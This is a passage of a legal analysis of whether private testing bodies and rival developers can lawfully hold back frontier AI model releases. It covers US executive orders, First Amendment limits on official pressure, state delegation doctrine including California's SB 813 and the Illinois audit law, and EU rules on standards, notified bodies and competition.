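President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) required several agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for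 up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

Private testing bodies have no role in this framework, and developers can decline to take part without breaking the law. One clause provides that nothing in that section of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Commerce still imposed a licence requirement under a different law less than two weeks later.

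Senator Mark Warner called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen, while Bessent defended its balance, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates a government-managed review period before release.

A President can't make a voluntary system mandatory by executive order alone. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The public-private regulator that the White House considered over the summer would have had the same problem if an executive order had been its only legal basis.

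An executive order can create duties for companies if a statute supports it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require some developers to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order used a power to collect information about an industry, which is much narrower than a power to delay the industry's products.

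Presidents have firmer control over federal agencies. In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order imposes no obligations on private parties and has no penalties. Only Congress can change the statutory definition.

Federal purchasing is probably the President's most useful tool here. An executive order could tell agencies not to buy a model while a hold is in force, or require suppliers to submit their models to the body's tests. The federal purchasing statute lets the President set policies that promote economy and efficiency, and a test for security faults is easy to justify on that basis. But several appeals courts refused to let President Biden use this power to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' employees. The power also has little effect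 on a developer that doesn't sell to the government.

### When officials lean on developers

Officials can sometimes get what they want without issuing an order. When Commerce sent its second letter on 26 June, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown doesn't name the company, which was probably OpenAI. The company called the limited release a "short-term step". After Commerce's treatment of Anthropic, a developer could reasonably wonder what would happen if it refused such a request.

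The White House accord gives officials another reason to call. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) quotes Clayton saying its first meeting produced "a protocol and path for making sure those Accords are implemented". Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force lacked a strategy backed by congressional authorisation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. One of the Force's vice-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whose FTC is investigating several of the companies concerned.

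The First Amendment limits this kind of pressure when officials use it to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor notices listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban or punish anything, but its notices mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions, and a police officer visited to ask what the distributor had done about the titles. The distributor withdrew the books. The Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor's cooperation was formally voluntary.

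In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group claimed that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with the group. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but they can't threaten a company to punish or suppress someone's speech. Judges consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

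If an official phones the non-member in the hypothetical case and says that the committee's evidence is alarming and a delay would be wise, that is persuasion. The call starts to look like a threat if the official adds that Commerce could always send another export letter. Even a polite request from Ferguson might sound like a threat, given the FTC's investigation.

### Is releasing a model speech?

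These precedents help the developer only if the pressure affects protected speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether releasing an AI model qualifies.

The best support for a First Amendment argument comes from earlier disputes over encryption. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website, but export rules required a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer that publishes its model's code can make much the same argument.

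The argument is weaker for model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads as an explanation. Courts also give less protection to what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for copying DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function. The government would argue that a hold based on a cyber test targets a model's ability to break into computers, not any idea it expresses.

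Most frontier developers sell access to a model without publishing its weights, so they would have to argue that the model's answers are speech. In 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech at that early stage of the case. But she allowed the company to raise its users' First Amendment right to receive information, which may be the stronger argument.

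This uncertainty also protects officials from damages. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Vullo*, the Second Circuit held in 2025 that Vullo was immune because the law was not clear enough when she acted. An official who pressed a developer to obey a private hold order would have an even stronger claim to immunity, though a court could still order the official to stop.

A developer has a much simpler case if officials threaten it for something it said. Just Security reports speculation that the government singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. If a developer publicly criticised the testing body and an official then threatened the developer with export controls in retaliation, the criticism would be protected speech whether or not the model was protected too.

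## What can a US state delegate to private evaluators?

A US state can let private evaluators inspect AI developers and report what they find. It can probably make some of their decisions binding too, if a state official can overrule them and the evaluators gain nothing from the result. In 2026 California and Illinois both gave private evaluators a formal role, but neither state let them stop a model.

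States have more freedom than Congress to delegate power to private evaluators. The separation of powers in the US Constitution applies to the federal government, and in *Highland Farms Dairy v. Agnew* (1937), a case about Virginia's milk commission, the Supreme Court left each state to divide power among its own institutions. A developer challenging a state law therefore can't use the part of the federal private nondelegation doctrine that is based on the separation of powers. It can still rely on the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires due process from states as the Fifth does from the federal government, and on the delegation rules that state courts enforce under their own constitutions.

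### The neighbours' veto

Two old property cases set the federal due process limit. In *Eubank v. Richmond* (1912), a city ordinance required officials to fix a building line whenever the owners of two-thirds of the property along one side of a block asked for one. Eubank already had a permit for his house when his neighbours asked, and the city fined him because part of the house crossed the new line. The Supreme Court held that the ordinance violated due process because his neighbours could restrict his land for their own benefit, or on a whim, and the city could not refuse.

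In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), a trustee wanted to build a larger home for elderly poor people. Seattle allowed this only if the owners of two-thirds of the property within 400 feet agreed in writing. The Court struck down the consent rule because the neighbours could refuse "for selfish reasons or arbitrarily", and nobody could review their refusal.

The Court had been more tolerant in *Thomas Cusack Co. v. Chicago* (1917). Chicago banned billboards on mostly residential blocks unless the owners of most of the frontage consented. The Court upheld the rule because the city could have banned the billboards outright, so the owners' consent only lifted a valid ban.

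A state that wanted to give a private body a veto over AI releases would rely on *Cusack*, which upheld a ban on billboards that neighbours could lift, and argue that a dangerous model is like a billboard. To use this argument, the state would first have to ban a defined class of dangerous models. The argument is reasonable, but the distinction between lifting a ban and imposing a restriction is thin, since the Seattle rule that the Court struck down also banned the larger home until the neighbours agreed. *Cusack* wouldn't help a committee of rival developers that put a hold on a model nobody had banned, which is close to what Eubank's neighbours did to him.

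### Tests in Texas and California

Texas has an unusually detailed test for private delegations, made up of eight questions that the Texas Supreme Court asked in *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997). The state had authorised the foundation, which was run by cotton growers, to fight the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton. If the growers in an area voted for the programme, the foundation could charge all of them for the work and enter their land to do it.

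1. Can a state agency or another branch of state government meaningfully review what the private body does?
2. Do the people affected have adequate representation in its decisions?
3. Does it only make rules, or does it also apply the law to particular people?
4. Does it have a financial or other personal interest that may conflict with its public job?
5. Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties?
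6. Is the delegation narrow in duration, extent and subject?
7. Does the body have special qualifications or training for the task?
8. Has the legislature given it sufficient standards to follow?

The court struck down the delegation because state officials had little control over the foundation and its directors were growers with money at stake. Later that year the legislature revived the programme with the state's agriculture commissioner in charge. Some delegations do pass the test. In *Proctor v. Andrews* (1998), the same court upheld a law that let a private arbitration association help choose the examiners who hear police officers' disciplinary appeals.

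California courts ask whether the legislature made the fundamental policy choices itself, and whether it provided enough direction and safeguards to prevent abuse. In the leading recent case, *Gerawan Farming v. Agricultural Labor Relations Board* (2017), the California Supreme Court upheld a law that let a mediator write a first contract when a farm and a union couldn't agree on one, and let a state board make it binding. Gerawan, a fruit grower, objected that the mediator was making law. The court disagreed because the statute listed factors for the mediator to consider, and the board and the courts could review the result. A private AI evaluator might pass the same test if it applied a statutory definition of danger and a state official reviewed its findings.

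### SB 813 as a certification bill

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records, according to the superseded versions in CalMatters' *SB 813*. In March its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for private AI regulators called multistakeholder regulatory organisations (MROs).

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill would have required the state attorney general to designate at least one multistakeholder regulatory organisation (MRO). The MRO would certify AI models and applications whose developers took enough care to prevent injury and property damage, and decertify those that fell short. If a certified model hurt someone, its developer would have a defence in court, except for intentional misconduct. The attorney general could revoke an MRO's designation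 but couldn't modify its plan for assessing developers. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, expected only a handful of bodies to qualify and named itself as one of them.

SB 813 resembles the "regulatory markets" proposed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which governments license private regulators that compete for customers. Hadfield and Clark would have required companies to buy a licensed regulator's services, while SB 813 let developers choose whether to use one and offered protection in court to those that did.

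No MRO could have blocked a release, because developers could have released models without a certificate. The delegation would mainly have disadvantaged people injured by AI, who could have lost a claim because a private organisation they had never dealt with had certified the model, using standards that the attorney general could not correct. A California court might have objected to this delegation, especially because each organisation applying to become an MRO would have audited its own independence from the industry.

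The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on condition that it be amended. Under the milder May text (Plural Policy, *SB 813*), certification would only have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care, so an injured person could still win by proving that it hadn't. The attorney general would also have set conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements for MROs' plans. The Senate Appropriations Committee nevertheless held the bill on 23 May 2025, which stopped it for that year.

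Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told reporters that the bill would return with a different kind of legal protection for companies, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The January 2026 version dropped the presumption and had a new state commission designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). By June the commission was also supposed to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety.

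That would have put a public body in charge of the standards, but it raised other objections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every use of AI. The Chamber also complained that the bill didn't make clear whether the standards would be advisory or would in practice be regulations. In August the legislature removed the commission and gave a smaller set of tasks to the state's Government Operations Agency. The final bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 67–6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

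### What an IVO can do under the enacted law

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces, gives almost all the public power to the agency. An IVO is an auditor "designated by the agency as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks" that an AI system or model poses. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish designation criteria and write procedures for deciding whether "to suspend or terminate the designation of an IVO". It must consider conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and false statements, among other things. A developer may pay the IVO that assesses it, but the payment can't depend on the result.

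The IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, governance and funding. The law doesn't require the IVO to report how any particular model performed. It also doesn't let the IVO impose a penalty, order a delay or issue a certificate that developers need.

Developers don't have to hire an IVO. The law doesn't require an audit "as a condition of developing, deploying, or operating an AI system or model" in California. A developer that receives a negative assessment can release the model the same day, and failing to meet one of the standards doesn't by itself make the developer liable.

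The assessment could still matter in a lawsuit if the model later hurts someone. The fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This wording covers the fact of the audit but leaves open how much a good or bad result should count. A victim's lawyer would want to show the jury a failing result as proof that the developer knew about the danger. This may discourage developers from commissioning an assessment they expect to fail. The 2025 bill partly avoided this problem by rewarding certification.

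### AB 1405 and the Illinois audits

Newsom signed a companion bill about auditors on the same day. Starting in 2029, anyone who wants to conduct a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*. A covered audit examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of a model's cyber abilities probably doesn't qualify, so the private testing body in the hypothetical case might never have to register.

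Auditors can't assess their own work or accept a job with a company while auditing it. The agency can investigate reported violations and refer them to the attorney general. It can also remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the state accountancy board investigates instead. These powers affect who may audit but don't extend to the models themselves.

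Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state to do so. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the framework and the Act's other rules on safety documents, but isn't asked to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

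The auditor reports significant departures and recommends improvements. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Only the attorney general can sue over a failure to follow the framework. A court then decides whether to impose a penalty, which can be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The auditor's opinion would be useful evidence, but neither the attorney general nor the court has to accept it.

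From 2027 the Act also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mostly lists owners, addresses and contacts. After a hearing, the emergency agency can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing one. Unlike a licensing body, it has no power to reject a statement because it thinks the model is dangerous.

| Law | What the private evaluator does | Who decides on a violation | Who can stop a model |
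|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, 2025 versions | Certifies and decertifies models | The MRO, for its own standards | Nobody |
| SB 813 as enacted | Assesses models if a developer asks | The agency, for IVOs' conduct | Nobody |
| AB 1405 | Audits compliance with other state laws | The agency or accountancy board, for auditors' conduct | Nobody |
| Illinois Act | Audits large developers every year | A court, if the attorney general sues; the emergency agency, for missing disclosures | Nobody, on safety grounds |

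The last column covers only what each law itself provides. A court could still stop a release under some other law.

The Illinois Act could also indirectly give a private hold order some legal force. From 2028, a large developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty. If the developer had promised in its framework to respect the testing body's holds, releasing the model on day 10 would violate state law, even though the body has no public power. The developer could remove the promise first, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. California's frontier AI law of 2025 also requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so a similar promise could already have some legal force there.

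No federal statute appears to override these state laws yet. However, a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to preempt many of them.

### The hold order under the Texas factors

The Texas test would apply if the state made the testing body's orders binding, for example by fining any developer that released a model in Texas during a hold. The middle column below assumes that Texas changed nothing else about the body. In the last column, independent experts test the model, the statute defines the danger, and a hold needs the signature of a state official, who can refuse or change it.

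| Question | Hold voted by the committee | Hold by experts and a state official |
|---|---|---|
| State review | None | Before the hold starts |
| Representation | The member has a committee seat, but the non-member doesn't | Either developer can answer the evidence |
| Rules or particular cases | Applies to one developer | Applies to one developer, but the official decides |
| Conflict of interest | Rivals vote | None, if the experts are truly independent |
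| Criminal power | None | None |
| Narrowness | One model for 60 days, with no limit on further holds | One model for 60 days, with renewal only by the official |
| Expertise | Strong | Strong |
| Legislative standards | None | A statutory definition of the danger |

The committee's version would probably fail. The committee's expertise and lack of criminal power count in its favor, and a single 60-day hold is fairly narrow. But the weaknesses that counted against the boll weevil foundation are worse here. The foundation's directors were at least growers who had to pay its charges themselves, whereas rival developers could gain customers from a hold at no loss to themselves.

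The version that requires an official's signature would probably survive a delegation challenge. The signature would also help the private body claim state-action immunity from antitrust law. But it wouldn't fully resolve the conflict of interest if the developer's competitors run the test, because the Texas court considers conflicts of interest separately from state review. An official who relies on a biased test may sign a hold that the evidence doesn't justify.

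### If the law required a private certificate

A developer can ignore an IVO under the enacted SB 813, so it has almost no basis for challenging the law as a delegation. The position would be very different if a state banned the release of any frontier model without a certificate from a private body. A refusal would then block the release, and the developer could not go ahead on day 60.

That would make several of the Texas answers worse, because no official would have decided anything about the particular model and the restriction would have no time limit. In California, the law would probably fail if the private body had decided how dangerous a model must be before the state keeps it off the market, because that is a fundamental policy choice. The state's best argument under the federal Constitution would rest on *Cusack*, provided that the legislature had defined the ban carefully and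 the certifiers had no stake in the outcome.

States sometimes rely on private certificates. Many require would-be lawyers to have a degree from a law school accredited by the American Bar Association, and courts have generally upheld those rules. But state supreme courts usually control admission to the bar and can make exceptions. An AI statute would be easier to defend in court if it gave a rejected developer a similar way to get approval without the private body, such as a test run by the state.

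Letting developers choose among several certifiers would also weaken any single body's veto. But the certifiers would compete for developers' business, and the easiest way to win it might be to pass more models. A state would need to compare the certifiers' results, which requires technical staff it may have hoped to avoid hiring.

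## What does European Union law allow private bodies to decide?

European Union law lets private organisations write detailed technical standards for AI, and from late 2027 it will let private certifiers keep certain AI systems off the market. For general-purpose models, which include frontier models, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has the power to restrict sales. A private body without public authority can still try to control releases, but it has to comply with EU competition law and sometimes with the rules on free movement between member states.

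### The scrap-metal levy in *Meroni*

In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community, the EU's forerunner, was short of scrap iron. Imported scrap cost more than local scrap, so the Community's executive, the High Authority, made all steel companies share the extra cost to stop local prices from rising to match. Agencies in Brussels, organised under private law, ran the scheme. They set the rate each company had to pay, according to Patrin (2021) in *Meroni Behind the Scenes*. Two Italian companies, both called Meroni, challenged the High Authority's demands for payment.

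The Court of Justice ruled for them in 1958. If the High Authority had worked out the charges itself, it would have had to give reasons and defend them in court. The agencies had no such duties, so the High Authority had given them more power than it had itself. The agencies also had wide discretion over how the scheme worked, which could let them run economic policy.

As Kozina, Martinić and Mihalić summarise the resulting rule, an institution may entrust some tasks to private bodies, but only by an express decision, and it can't confer powers that it lacks. It can delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court can strictly review against objective criteria set by the institution. A private body could probably check whether a model exceeds a fixed score, but choosing the score is a policy decision here too.

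The High Authority's representative could make any of the agencies' decisions wait for the High Authority's approval, but the Court said this was not enough. A similar arrangement in the United States would be an AI test whose updates apply at once unless the supervising agency steps in.

### The ESMA judgment

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) is an EU agency. A 2012 regulation, passed after the financial crisis, let it restrict short selling, in which investors sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Stanley explains in *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets* that ESMA could act only if the markets or the financial system faced a threat that national authorities had not dealt with or could not deal with. ESMA also had to consult other authorities, and its measures expired after three months unless it renewed them.

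The United Kingdom argued that the regulation gave ESMA too much discretion under *Meroni*. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, described the task as balancing the usefulness of agencies against the risk of "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power", as European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014) reports. The Court upheld the regulation, finding that ESMA's powers were "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review" (quoted in Repasi, *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice*, 2014).

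The Court presented its decision as an application of *Meroni*, but in practice it relaxed the rule. Judging whether short selling threatens the financial system takes a good deal of discretion, and a ban affects everyone who trades the shares.

The Court's relaxation of the *Meroni* limits probably doesn't extend to private bodies. The Court pointed out that private law governed the agencies in *Meroni*, whereas the EU legislature had created ESMA. It also relied on treaty articles that let people challenge the acts of EU "bodies, offices and agencies" in the EU courts. Those articles don't cover a private testing organisation, so a developer could not challenge the organisation's order directly in those courts. Under *Meroni*, such an organisation can still carry out narrow tasks.

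Even EU agencies sometimes need another institution's approval. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, drew up a plan to sell Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. The Commission endorsed the plan the same morning. In *Commission v Single Resolution Board* (2024), the Court held that the endorsement gave the plan its legal force, so any legal challenge had to be against the endorsement. An official's signature on a hold order would have much the same effect, and the case shows that approval can be quick.

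### How a harmonised standard acquires legal force

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for sorting job applicants and AI safety components in some products. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The European Commission described the procedure for these standards in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

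1. The Commission sends a request that lists the legal requirements the standards should cover. For high-risk systems it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations, in 2023 and sent an amended request in 2025.
2. A joint committee of the two organisations, called JTC 21, drafts the standards. Seven Commission officials can attend its meetings as observers and advisers, but they can't vote. Anyone with an interest can comment on the drafts.
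3. The Commission assesses each finished standard against its request and the Act.
4. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities must then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A developer may ignore the standard, but it has to prove compliance another way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof.

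The European Parliament and member states can object to a published standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to that standard. If a standard falls short of the Act, the Commission can write its own rules, called common specifications.

The Commission doesn't approve every standard it reviews. It decided that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, was unsuitable because its concept of risk differed from the Act's. It also found several problems when it examined JTC 21's drafts in February 2025.

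### When a private standard becomes law

In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court of Justice said that it could interpret the harmonised standard for crushed rock, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. A private organisation had written the text, but the Commission had requested it, monitored the work and given it legal effect. The case began after James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin with rock from Irish Asphalt. The floors and walls cracked because the rock contained pyrite, which can make rock swell. The builder sued, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the standard was within that court's power to interpret.

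In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two nonprofits asked the European Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards organisations, which earn money by selling the texts. The Court held that an overriding public interest required disclosure, since people must be able to find out what the law is.

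These judgments strengthen an old objection to the system. If a standard is part of the law, the private bodies that draft it are making law, but *Meroni* allows them only defined executive tasks. The problem is worse for AI standards than for standards on crushed rock, because AI standards also affect fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* argues that standards can't be used to certify compliance with those rights at all, because whether a right has been violated depends too much on context and must be decided by a judge.

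The best reply to this objection is that a standard has no legal effect until the Commission publishes a reference to it, and that developers can comply in other ways. The Court relied on the Commission's control in *James Elliott* and didn't suggest that the system violated *Meroni*. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it is "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance" as long as a draft meets the legal requirements. The FTC was in a similar position under the original horse-racing statute, which required it to approve rules even if it disagreed with their policy. The objection has some force, though it would be much stronger if developers had to follow the standard.

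The EU has sometimes made a private measuring method compulsory. One directive set maximum tar and nicotine levels for cigarettes and required manufacturers to measure them using ISO methods. The Court upheld the directive in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), but said that methods the EU had not published could not bind the general public. An AI law could similarly set the danger level itself and use a private cyber test to measure it. At least the test's method and passing score would have to be available, as in the United States, even if the questions stayed secret.

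### Who writes the AI standards?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public couldn't find out who employed its experts. The Commission replied that it held no documents on this and cited a survey by a JTC 21 task group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. A headcount doesn't show who has the most influence over the text, though, and companies can usually afford to send people to more meetings.

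*Public.Resource.Org* doesn't resolve the complaint, because that case concerned finished standards. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court had not decided whether the public could also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The Commission thinks it must withhold drafting documents to protect the standards organisations' commercial interests. On 27 November Anjinho asked it to make the development of standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

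### One standard so far, and later deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for the AI standards, in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one standard and were still working on the rest, according to an updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission has since published the reference to that standard, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of developers of high-risk AI. Following it creates no presumption that any particular system is accurate or secure.

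The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, duties for listed uses, such as AI in employment or border control, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points developers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't create a presumption of conformity. So the private testing body in the hypothetical case couldn't yet turn its cyber test into a harmonised standard for frontier models, even with CEN and CENELEC's support.

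### Notified bodies

A notified body is a certifier, often a private company, that a member state has designated to check products before they go on sale. The AI Act lets notified bodies examine some high-risk systems. They can ask for the developer's documents and test results, and for access to the trained model if those aren't enough.

If a system doesn't meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why. If a certified system later stops meeting them, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the developer fixes the fault by a deadline the body sets. The body's response must be proportionate, and the developer must have a way to appeal. When the Act requires a certificate, the developer can't lawfully sell the system in the EU without one.

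This is the closest thing in EU law to a private release restriction, but it covers rather few systems.

| AI system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, such as facial recognition, that fully follows harmonised standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
| Biometric system without standards to follow, or that follows them only in part | A notified body |
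| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, if it needs an outside assessment | A public authority acting as the notified body |
| Most other listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring | The developer |
| AI safety component in a product that already needs an outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The notified body for that product |
| General-purpose model | No notified body |

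National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* explains that the product route applies only if the product already needs a notified body's assessment. A notified body can therefore review a frontier model only indirectly. If a company builds a diagnostic device on the model, the notified body can refuse to certify the device, but it can't stop the developer from selling the model to everyone else.

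The powers of notified bodies fit *Meroni*'s idea of executive power fairly well, because the law sets the requirements and someone can review the result. *Meroni* may not apply to these bodies directly, though, because member states designate them. The fit is also worse while the standards are missing, because a developer of facial recognition then has to use a notified body, and that body must decide for itself what "appropriate" cybersecurity means.

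A committee of rival developers couldn't become a notified body, because the AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of both the developer it assesses and that developer's competitors. An American nonprofit would generally also need to set up a legal entity in a member state to become one.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that any frontier model should exceed.

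The Commission alone enforces these duties, mainly through its AI Office. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026.

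A private testing body could work within this system as an expert or a source of evidence. *Meroni* would pose little obstacle because the Commission would make the decision, which the developer could challenge in the EU courts. The United States still has no public body with the Commission's statutory power to keep a frontier model off the market.

However, the Act doesn't require a developer to get the Commission's permission before releasing a general-purpose model. The Commission may therefore have to act after the release, and withdrawing a model works only if the developer still controls the copies.

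### Private certifiers and free movement

Some private bodies control access to a market without any official power to do so. Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings for water pipes. A private German association, the DVGW, certified the fittings in 2000 but cancelled the certificate in 2005, after introducing a new 3,000-hour test. It also refused to accept a report from an Italian laboratory it had not accredited.

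The Court of Justice held in *Fra.bo* (2012) that the DVGW, a private German certification body, had to comply with the rules on free movement of goods, which normally bind member states, because the DVGW in effect controlled who could sell pipe fittings in Germany. No law required its certificate, but German law presumed that certified fittings met the legal requirements, and almost all German customers bought only those.

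An AI testing body would be in a similar position if a member state accepted its certificate as proof of compliance and customers refused to buy models without one. It would then have to justify its tests, and perhaps accept equivalent results from another competent laboratory. Access to a model is usually a service rather than a good, but since *Walrave* (1974) the Court has also applied the freedom to provide services to private organisations' collective rules. An American developer would probably need to sue through an EU subsidiary, because only companies formed in the EU can rely on that freedom.

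### Prior approval by a competitor

EU competition law is the more likely obstacle for a body that developers run themselves. The International Skating Union organises speed-skating events and also decides whether other organisers may hold them. Its rules let it ban skaters for life if they took part in an event it hadn't approved. Two Dutch skaters complained after the threat of a ban kept them out of a planned event in Dubai.

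FIFA and UEFA, football's world and European governing bodies, had a similar power over new competitions. When a group of leading clubs announced a Super League in 2021, the two organisations warned that participating clubs and players could lose access to FIFA and UEFA tournaments.

The Court of Justice decided both cases on 21 December 2023. It accepted that a sport may need common rules and some system of prior approval. But an organisation that competes in a market while deciding who else may enter has a conflict of interest, so its approval criteria must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory, its penalties must be proportionate, and the people affected must be able to get an effective review. The rules in both cases lacked these safeguards, so they restricted competition by their nature. The Court didn't decide whether anyone had to approve the Super League.

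A member state can't avoid this problem by giving the competitor an official veto. In Greece, anyone holding a motorcycle race needed consent from ELPA, a motoring club that organised races itself. In *MOTOE* (2008), the Court held that the Greek law broke competition rules because it placed no limits on ELPA's veto and provided no review. A national law that let a committee of developers approve their rivals' models would have the same defect.

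EU law also has a direct warning for companies that want to slow a technology together. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits anticompetitive agreements, specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. (Daimler reported the cartel and paid nothing.)

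EU law leaves somewhat more room for safety arguments than *Professional Engineers*, the American case on engineers' fees. The Court has sometimes allowed private rules that restrict competition but serve a legitimate public aim, although in the 2023 cases it refused to extend this to agreements that restrict competition by their nature. Developers can defend even those agreements under Article 101(3) if they prove that customers get a fair share of the benefits, that the restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains. A longer or broader joint delay would be harder to defend this way.

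### The hold order in Europe

Suppose the member and the non-member both plan to sell their models in the EU. The committee's vote has no more force there than in the United States. Even an agreement by the member to wait would be void under Article 101 if it unlawfully restricted competition. An American antitrust exemption such as the one in the Banks–Schiff bill wouldn't change that.

The committee's order would be hard to defend under the skating and Super League judgments because rivals cast the votes, the charter contains no criteria for a delay, and nobody independent can review the result. The safeguards that reduce the body's antitrust risk in the United States would fix much of this, provided any appeal ended well before day 60. The safeguards would also matter to the non-member if European cloud providers agreed to host only models the body had approved.

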